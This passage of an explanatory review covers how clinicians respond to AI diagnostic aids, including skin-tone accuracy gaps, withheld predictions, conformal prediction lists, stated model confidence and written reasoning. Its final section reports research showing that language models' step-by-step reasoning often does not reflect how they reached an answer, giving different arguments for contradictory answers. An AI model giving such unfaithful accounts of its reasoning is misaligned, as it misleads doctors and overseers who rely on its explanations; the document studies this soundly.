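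The FDA responded with a requirement and a warning. The labelling says that there is less data on melanoma in patients with skin types IV to VI, and that doctors should base the decision to refer them for a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on clinical concern. The warning is honest, and a doctor can apply it to individual patients. But it leaves her relying mainly on her own judgement, when she bought the device because that judgement was not good enough.

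The company must also test the device further after launch. The Hospitalist quotes the FDA as requiring studies in groups representative of the American population, including groups with few melanomas in the earlier studies. An FDA advisory panel had some doubts about leaving these studies until after launch. It wanted studies to include all skin types and worried that companies might lose the motivation to collect data on darker skin once a product was on the market. The compendium of November 2025, almost two years after the authorisation, still carried the warning about limited data.

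DermaSensor is not unusual in this respect. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* summarises earlier reviews of skin cancer AI, several of which did not discuss skin tone.

### Help from AI on light and dark skin

Better data would show whether a device is equally accurate on light and dark skin, but not whether a doctor will be equally accurate on both when she uses it. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested this with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries.

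The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases, mostly ones that look inflamed, such as eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. For each photograph they typed up to three possible diagnoses. They then saw an AI system's suggestion and could ignore it, add it to their list or put it first. The researchers told the doctors that the system made mistakes, but not how often. It was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy on light and dark skin. Some doctors instead saw a version in which the researchers had corrected most of the errors to imitate a better system. That version was right 84% of the time.

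Without help, the dermatologists had the right disease among their three guesses for 38% of the images, and the primary care doctors for 19%. Both groups were about four points less accurate on dark skin. The gap was seven points for primary care doctors who said that most or all of their patients were white.

On the eight main diseases, suggestions from the 47% system raised the accuracy of the dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and the primary care doctors' from 13% to 22%. But the suggestions also widened the gap in the primary care doctors' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among the dermatologists.

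A system that was equally accurate on light and dark skin helped non-specialists more with light-skinned patients. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted these doctors to consider another disease, and that non-specialists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. If so, the gap arose because the doctors had more difficulty checking the AI's suggestions on dark skin, and no improvement in the dataset would remove that difficulty. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

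The study has other limits as a guide to devices such as DermaSensor. The doctors had a single photograph and could not ask the patient anything, and most of the diseases were not cancers. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt a label that states only the software's accuracy for each skin tone. A developer could add how accurate family doctors were on each skin tone when they used the device, which would be more relevant to the doctor who has to decide.

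Small details of the screen also affected accuracy. When the button for ranking the AI's suggestion first was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the primary care doctors' accuracy with AI fell by seven points, most of what they had gained from the AI.

### Telling people about a skin model's weaknesses

Warnings about limits are useful only if they change how people treat a result. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 members of the British public, so the findings may not carry over to doctors. Each participant judged 15 results from a model that checks photographs for melanoma. Each result came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score, which showed how closely the photograph resembled the model's training images.

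The researchers varied what people learned beforehand. Some saw no examples, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the model's answer a great deal even though the lesion stayed the same. Only this briefing reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the model's performance.

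Which 15 cases people happened to see made considerably more difference than any briefing. Their trust did not come to match the model's performance more closely as they worked through the cases, even though they saw a reliability score with each one.

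## A model that withholds its opinion when it may be wrong

The reliability score in Ventura's melanoma experiment left people to discount doubtful results themselves. A developer can instead hide results that are likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. A program that estimates the probability of pneumonia might show its estimate only when it is above 80% or below 20%, and otherwise leave the doctor to decide without it. Stricter limits hide more good advice along with more errors.

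The design seems to suit a doctor who has to answer for the decision. A withheld result signals doubt, which a radiologist in the Belgian study found missing from such software. Non-specialists also don't have to interpret a heat map or a probability.

Researchers have mostly evaluated selective prediction by simulation. They collect the doctors' and the model's answers to the same cases separately, then calculate how the two would have done together, using the doctor's unaided answer wherever the model would have withheld its own. This assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides as she would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour's group at Michigan, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians.

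### The experiment on withheld predictions

The participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from nine American states, with a median of five years in practice. Almost all worked in hospital medicine. They read cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in the group's earlier heat-map experiment. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these, or none. For each patient, participants therefore decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the right answers.

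All participants first assessed three patients without AI. For the next six patients, a model scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100. A score above 50 meant the condition was likely. For three of these six patients, the researchers had classed at least one prediction as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. They randomly assigned 125 participants to see every score. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful scores. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message implied nothing about whether the patient had the condition.

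The results below cover only the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered five. The remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. A simulation would not have predicted that rise, because it would have kept the rate at 31%.

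Withholding prevented nearly all the unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions had caused, but none of the missed treatments. That is a poor trade-off if missed treatments do more harm, as Jabbour and colleagues think they may in respiratory failure. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome they had registered in advance, followed a similar pattern.

### Why a neutral message may have discouraged treatment

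The researchers suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean the patient did not have the condition, despite what they had confirmed at the start. They may also have given more weight to the conditions with visible scores, because those came to mind more easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and a deferral for pneumonia. The clinician already has an explanation for the breathlessness, so she prescribes a diuretic and doesn't think hard enough about antibiotics.

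The experiment can't separate these explanations, but clinicians don't seem to have felt reassured. They rated the cases slightly harder when the model withheld some predictions, averaging 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.20 when it showed all of them and 1.17 without AI. They still treated fewer of the patients who needed treatment.

Withholding all of the AI's output might work better. In an earlier experiment by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues on a conservation task, people saw either all of the output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. The task and participants were so different that this is only a hint. A developer could also state how often patients have the disease when the model withholds a score. "Of 100 patients with no pneumonia score, 40 had pneumonia" would be much harder to misread as "no pneumonia". The Michigan experiment did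 not test such a message.

The effects also seemed to vary with training and experience.

| Group | Correct decisions: no AI, shown, withheld | Missed treatments: no AI, shown, withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66%, 48%, 61% | 31%, 43%, 41% |
| 191 physicians | 62%, 52%, 54% | 32%, 40%, 43% |
| 181 clinicians new to decision-support tools | 64%, 52%, 55% | 30%, 43%, 43% |
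| 78 clinicians who had used such tools | 61%, 52%, 61% | 35%, 38%, 37% |

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose medical training is shorter than physicians', lost the most accuracy when they saw the wrong predictions and recovered the most when the model withheld them. But the share of needed treatments they missed was then about ten percentage points higher than without AI, and the same was true of physicians. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, withholding fully restored accuracy and barely increased missed treatments.

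The study was too small to test differences between these groups, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so it does not show that training would solve the problem. The researchers think formal training might help, but they tested only a short introduction.

### Withholding without knowing the answers

The experiment's largest limitation is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions. Only about 10% of those 28 were right, compared with 91% of the other 107. This was a sensible way to study how clinicians react to a deferral without also testing a particular method of detecting errors, but hospitals can't select predictions this way because they don't know the diagnoses in advance.

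A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from its own uncertainty. This fails when the model is confidently wrong. A rule that hides only uncertain predictions would have displayed every confident error of the age-biased pneumonia model in the group's heat-map experiment. A real system would also hide more correct advice than the one tested here, and this study provides little evidence of how much harm that would do. The 55% accuracy is therefore probably optimistic for a system that has to find its own errors.

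The study was also an online survey in which no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. The participants regularly treat patients like these, and doctors from other specialties might react differently when the model withholds its prediction.

Another design would take the doctor's uncertainty into account. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a meeting report, summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard about an experiment with 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, although the AI alone outperformed most of them. Assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest, with AI advice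 only when they are unsure. But a doctor who is confidently wrong would get no advice, and a family doctor may not know when she should be unsure.

### A list of diagnoses with a guaranteed hit rate

A system can also express doubt by naming several diagnoses. Doctors do this themselves in a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how long the list should be, so that it includes the true diagnosis for a set share of patients. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, which works with any model that gives each diagnosis a probability:

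1. The developer chooses a hit rate, such as 80%, and sets aside some patients with known diagnoses whom the model has not seen in training.
2. The model assigns probabilities to the possible diagnoses for each of these patients. The patient's score is 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one at position (n + 1) × hit rate, rounded up, where n is the number of patients set aside. This score is the cut-off, q.
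4. For each new patient, the program lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a program chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, and every patient has exactly one of them. The developer sets aside nine patients, and the model gives their true diagnoses probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Each patient's score is 1 minus that probability. For a hit rate of 80%, the developer multiplies 0.8 by 10, which is one more than the number of patients, and so takes the eighth-lowest score, 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The program then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. For a hit rate of 90%, the developer takes the ninth-lowest score, 0.90, and the program lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%.

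| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 84% | 48% |
| Heart failure | 11% | 37% |
| COPD | 5% | 15% |
| List for an 80% hit rate | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure |
| List for a 90% hit rate | Pneumonia, heart failure | All three |

If a new patient comes from the same population as the nine, her score is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest among the ten. Her true diagnosis makes the list if her score is among the lowest eight, so the chance is 80%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, but a bad model's lists are long or arbitrary.

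A hit rate of 95% would need a tenth score, and there are only nine, so the program could guarantee that rate only by listing every diagnosis for every patient.

A doctor can use a good list to decide what to do next. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) applied the method to models that classify cancers. For one breast cancer patient, the three entries on the list differed in the tumour's level of the protein HER2: low, none or indeterminate. The choice of treatment depends on HER2, so the list pointed to a further laboratory test. Across four tasks, the list contained the right answer in 79.7% of cases where the model's first choice was wrong. This figure means little without the length of the lists, since a list of every possible answer would score 100%.

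MIT CSAIL's *Making AI models more trustworthy for high-stakes settings* reports that in practice the lists are often far too long to be useful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the lists for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given the same images. The lists reliably included the true class, but often added classes the experts would have considered unlikely.

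### What the guarantee does not cover for one patient

A "90% guaranteed" label above a list of diagnoses means that, averaged over all patients, 90% of such lists contain the true diagnosis. The rate can be much lower for some patients. If 900 of 1,000 patients are typical and their lists contain the true diagnosis 96% of the time, the lists for the other 100 could be right only 36% of the time and the overall rate would still be 90%. A doctor who sees the label will probably misread it as a 90% chance that her own patient has one of the listed diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

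A developer can calculate separate cut-offs for particular groups, but a 95% guarantee for any group requires data from at least 19 of its patients. With fewer, the list has to include every possible diagnosis. The main DermaSensor study had only 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles among patients with darker skin, too few to support such a guarantee for them.

The guarantee is also an average over the many sets of patients that the developer might have set aside for calibration, whereas a hospital will normally calibrate a system once and then use it for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how far the hit rate from a single calibration can fall below the promised rate, using images of colon tissue and a promised rate of 90%. When they calibrated on only ten images, 19%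 of the calibrations produced a true hit rate below 85%. The problem disappeared with 200 images. A doctor would therefore need to know the number of calibration cases as well as the promised percentage.

The guarantee can also fail if the new patients differ from those the developer set aside. A hospital with sicker patients or a different scanner can't assume the promised rate still applies.

Even when the guarantee holds, the list doesn't show how plausible each diagnosis is, as Hullman and colleagues point out. Patient B's 90% list would look the same whether COPD had a probability of 33% or 10%. The method also counts every omission equally, whether the program leaves out a melanoma or a wart. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a version that limits severe errors. In three imaging tests, it could certify a severe-error rate of at most 5% for two, COVID-19 and skin lesions,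 but could not certify a rate of at most 1% for any. The tests had too few severe cases to support the 1% limit, even if the program had made no severe errors.

### Experiments with people who used such lists

People without medical training have done better with these lists in some experiments. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that participants were more accurate with lists that grew longer as the model became less certain than with fixed-length lists. But accuracy fell for some groups in the data, which *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) treats as a serious concern if doctors were to use the lists for diagnosis.

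Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested the idea with 62 cardiologists. For each ECG, a simulated AI system gave one group a single suggested reading and the other a set of possible readings. Cardiologists who received the sets were significantly more accurate, particularly on complex cases (by about half a standard deviation) and among those with less than ten years' experience (by about two thirds). These are moderate effects. Written explanations that fitted the case improved accuracy further.

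This is encouraging, though a set of answers naturally has more chances than a single answer to include the right one. A cardiologist can compare the tracing with each possibility and choose. A family doctor who receives the same three readings may not know how to choose, but she could still see that the tracing is ambiguous and send it to someone who can interpret it. Because the AI was simulated, the experiment can't show whether doctors would do as well with the longer, less tidy lists that real models produce.

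*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) describes a system that withholds its opinion on some images, leaving them to a person, and gives a list of possible labels for the rest. People were more accurate with it than with lists alone, but they were classifying photographs of everyday things, so the result doesn't show how doctors would respond when a system withholds its opinion.

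### How sure a language model claims to be

A developer can ask a language model to state its confidence after each answer, in words or as a number such as "90% confident". This is easy to add, but the model generates the number as text, just like the answer, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the answers are right.

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested two small open models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. They also used an AUC to measure how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is again no better than chance. They then retrained the models to state their confidence more accurately. The table gives MedGemma's results before and after retraining.

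| Questions | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUC for telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest set, also the source of the training questions | 70.5%, then 80.5% | 0.146, then 0.184 | 0.63, then 0.93 |
| Middle set | 45.5%, then 46.3% | 0.445, then 0.097 | 0.53, then 0.64 |
| Hardest set | 23.8%, then 23.4% | 0.656, then 0.184 | 0.49, then 0.51 |

If the original model was overconfident throughout, as the paper's description suggests, these figures imply an average stated confidence of about 85% to 90% on all three sets. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 24% across the same sets. A doctor who saw "90%" on one of the hardest questions could not have told from that figure that the model was usually wrong on such questions.

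To retrain the model, the researchers had it answer each question ten times and taught it to state the share of answers that were right as its confidence. They also gave it versions with a black image in place of the scan, so that its confidence would fall when it had no evidence. This worked quite well on the middle set. On the hardest set, the model's average confidence came much closer to its actual accuracy, but its confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A doctor who saw the lower number would have reason to distrust these answers in general, but it would not help her find the quarter that were correct. Larger models may do better, and the study involved no doctors.

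### Whether detailed uncertainty makes people check

A long answer from a language model may be right about the disease and wrong about the test for it, so a single uncertainty score for the whole answer seems crude. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) examined whether more detailed information about uncertainty would make people check answers more. The 192 participants were American adults who had a degree and some experience with language models but did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions using prepared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. They could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

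One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or coloured highlighting on each uncertain word.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

People who saw a score for each step checked less, even though they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers suggest that these people could judge the answer's reliability from the display without looking elsewhere. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI to 73.0% but did not significantly change how often people checked. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. One likely reason is that the model was often confident when it was wrong, so even an attentive reader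 could not have relied on the scores. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between them came from the level of detail.

Doctors may respond to wrong advice differently from laypeople. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

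*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a language model trained to recognise and explain uncertainty in a diagnosis and tested on 200 cases from patients' records. Medical experts who used it were better at recognising when a diagnosis was uncertain and explaining why, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

ConfiDx's disagreement seems to have been a useful warning. It disagreed with the experts' first diagnosis in 42 cases, and the experts were wrong in 28 of them. It agreed in the other 158, and they were wrong in only ten. If the experts had rechecked every disagreement, they would have reviewed about a fifth of the cases, including nearly three quarters of those they had got wrong. They would still have had to work out the right diagnosis, and the model may not have helped much, since on its own it was less accurate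 than they were.

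## Written reasoning from language models

A language model can generate reasons for a diagnosis as easily as it generates a confidence figure. It might write that a patient's fever, cough and crackling breath sounds point to pneumonia, and that a normal heart size counts against heart failure. A doctor needs no training in heat maps or probabilities to read this and compare it with what she knows about the patient. Developers or doctors usually get such reasons by telling the model to work step by step before it answers, which AI researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. They can also ask for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, or for one diagnosis without an explanation.

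Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared these three formats in an experiment with 101 American radiologists, who had almost 14 years of medical experience on average. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a few lines of text and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis without any options to choose from. The cases came from a quiz series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the rest to receive advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. Of those who received advice, 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 saw five ranked diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw step-by-step reasoning that ended in a single diagnosis.

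| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80%, counting the first diagnosis |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

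The last column gives ranges because the researchers counted wrong diagnoses with accurate explanations separately from those with inaccurate ones. Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that clearly improved on working without AI. It also beat the diagnosis alone by 7.2 points and the ranked list by 9.7. Yet the radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful.

### How much the reasoning itself contributed

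Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors recognise when the model is wrong. Their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis alone followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. The reasoning seems to have made more difference when the model was right. Radiologists who saw it accepted correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw the diagnosis alone. A format that makes doctors more likely to accept correct advice, but not wrong advice, is still useful, but it doesn't help them find errors.

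Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it worked step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. If the two formats differed on only that one case, that case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gain. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so those who saw its reasoning would have scored higher by copying its answer each time.

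To remove this difference, the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 77.6% without AI, and reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that the model was right in nearly all of them. The comparison is therefore too small to rule out a benefit from reasoning, and it provides almost no evidence about how radiologists handle the model's errors.

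Other checks gave mixed results. In a statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. When the researchers instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage was not statistically significant. Each group had only 23 to 30 people, and nobody measured their ability beforehand, so one group may have had better radiologists. Reasoning probably helped somewhat, but the 12.2-point figure also includes the effect of more accurate advice and possibly luck in the assignment.

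The finding about ranked lists is more reliable because the difference is so large. But the model made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and the researchers don't report how often unaided radiologists made the same mistakes. Some of the seven patients for whom the list began with a wrong diagnosis may have looked like typical cases of that diagnosis, which could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

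Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This could have happened with four of the seven patients, whose correct diagnosis was not listed. For the other three, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, so a radiologist who chose the first had also seen the correct one. The third, fourth and fifth entries were not correct for any patient. The conformal sets that helped Folgado's cardiologists are longer when the model is less certain, but GPT-4 listed five diagnoses every time, so the length of its lists did not show how certain it was.

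The participants were all specialists who read scans for a living, including the 57 who practised general radiology. The model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and Spitzer and colleagues think ranked lists may work better as accuracy improves. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging published in *Radiology* in August 2026. In that study, better reasons from a language model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept the wrong ones.

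### Dermatology experiments with the public and primary care doctors

Two experiments on skin disease (summarised in Columbia DBMI's article on misinformed patients) more closely reflect a non-specialist's position. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors with an average of six years in practice. Each participant judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's prediction with a confidence figure, or the same prediction explained by a heat map, similar images or written reasons. Some gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's first.

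Members of the public judged whether a mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs each person saw. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
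| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, written reasons gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate system, written reasons would still be the better choice on average as long as the system was right more than about 58% of the time. But people found the reasons persuasive even when dermatologists had rated them poor, and when the AI was wrong, the reasons made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

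The doctors had a harder task, typing up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Most photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the photographs without the AI, and using it raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points), although a difference of that size could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

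Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her own training, "so a bad explanation gets caught." The doctors' low starting accuracy makes this hard to establish. If they were right about only one photograph in nine without help, wrong advice could change very few correct answers. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would count as unaffected. Micocci's family doctors, whose accuracy did fall, had far more correct answers to lose. The researchers would have to report how often Xu's doctors copied bad advice to show whether they resisted it.

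A comparison with 320 medical students partly answers this objection, because the students did the same difficult task and relied on the AI more. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right, and more students than doctors fell into this class. But a doctor who never copies the AI can also fall into it because she can't diagnose the photographs that the AI gets wrong. Deferential doctors had been much less accurate before they saw any advice, which is to be expected whether they copied the AI or just couldn't diagnose those photographs.

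One benefit of written reasons was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient or order a test, so this closer match may matter as much to her as a few points of accuracy.

Among doctors who saw written reasons, deference also seemed to depend on the order of events. The share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher if the AI's answer came first, a difference of about four people, because the experiment spread 153 doctors over eight versions. Xu and colleagues still recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and Zewe's article suggests that the AI could then point out other conditions to consider. But Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which family doctors diagnosed simulated patients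 more accurately when they received suggestions before forming a hypothesis, and gained little from later suggestions. Diagnosing first may therefore protect a doctor's own judgement but lose the benefit of some good advice, and the protection was incomplete for Micocci's doctors, who had also diagnosed first.

In Xu's experiments, an image-reading model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, wrote the reasons for it. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and instructed it to explain the diagnosis briefly, using only criteria it was certain of. They did not ask it whether the diagnosis was right. For one harmless mole that the first model had called a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". That may well have been true of the mole, but it had nothing to do with how the first model had reached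 its answer.

### Why written steps may not show how the model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program looked them up in a record of the rules it had run. A language model has no such record. It produces each word of its answer and its reasons by a calculation on a very large set of numbers, and any reasons it writes after the answer cannot have influenced that answer.

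With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasons first and uses them as input when it generates the answer. The reasons can therefore affect the answer, but the calculation may already favour one diagnosis before the model has written any, and the steps may merely lead up to it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical purpose of these steps as giving the model more room to compute. It also points out that users often don't see the steps. Some products show a summary written by a smaller model, or only a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads "the model's reasoning" on the screen may be reading one model's summary of another model's text.

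A fairly simple experiment can show whether the steps matter. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues tested commercial language models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions:

1. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning in steps.
2. The researchers replace one step with the word "redacted" and run the model again.
3. If the answer changes, they count that step as a cause of the answer.
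4. They put the step back, remove the next one, and repeat this for every step.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that only about 10% of the steps in a model's written reasoning caused its diagnosis. Removing any one of the other steps typically left the diagnosis unchanged. Removing a step also improved the answer about as often as it made it worse, which suggests the model was not basing its answer on those steps.

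The test can miss real causes of a model's answer. Suppose a model relies on both a fever and a raised white-cell count, and either would be enough to make it answer "infection". Removing only one would not change the answer, even though the model used both. The study was also small and covered only multiple-choice questions, where the listed options may help the model more than its own reasoning does.

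*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), a larger audit, changed facts about the patient in four sets of medical questions and tested 14 models. After 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits, the model neither accounted for the new fact in its reasoning nor changed its answer. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of those edits, so the missing fact in the reasoning is more worrying than the unchanged answer. A doctor who reads an explanation that leaves out an important finding can't tell whether the model weighed the finding and dismissed it or never used it. The audit also found that corrupting the reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged, and that models that reasoned step by step did no better than models that answered directly.

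Outside medicine, the evidence is mixed. Many earlier experiments planted a hint in the question and checked whether the model followed it without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether one drug is safer than another and when asked the reverse. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three such models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that experiment tested only one type of hint.

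Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes one position in its title, but it cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another arguing that the measured rate depends on the software that classifies the answers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in a 2025 post cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that a model's reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful". That may be true for someone who monitors thousands of outputs for warning signs, but a doctor has only one explanation of one diagnosis, and on present evidence she shouldn't assume that it describes how the model reached its answer.

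### Checking the reasons against the patient's chart

How much this matters depends on why the doctor wants the reasons. A doctor checking whether a model uses the wrong evidence needs an accurate account of the evidence it used. If the age-biased pneumonia model from the Michigan heat-map experiment had come with written reasons that mentioned cough and fever but not age, they would have hidden its bias.

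A doctor can also treat the model's reasons as an argument about her patient. Suppose the model writes that the patient has a fever, a new cough and crackles at the base of the right lung, and that these suggest pneumonia. She can look up the temperature in the chart, ask about the cough and listen to the chest. If the patient has no fever, the argument is weaker, whatever process produced it. If all three findings are present and do suggest pneumonia, she has grounds for the diagnosis that she can defend as her own. Doctors can assess a colleague's reasons in the same way, even if the colleague reached the diagnosis by instinct and found the reasons afterwards. *A rubric landscape* points out that scoring sheets for clinical reasoning can be used to verify what a model has stated but not why it stated it. To find out why, researchers have to change something and run the model again, which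 a doctor on a ward has no time to do.

Checking the facts in a model's reasoning is useful only if wrong diagnoses come with false statements more often than right ones do. Suppose a model is right for 80% of patients, and a doctor who checks its reasons finds a false statement in those given for 40% of its wrong diagnoses and 5% of its right ones.

| Of 1,000 diagnoses | Right | Wrong | Share that are wrong |
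|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a false fact | 40 | 80 | 67% |
| She finds none | 760 | 120 | 14% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

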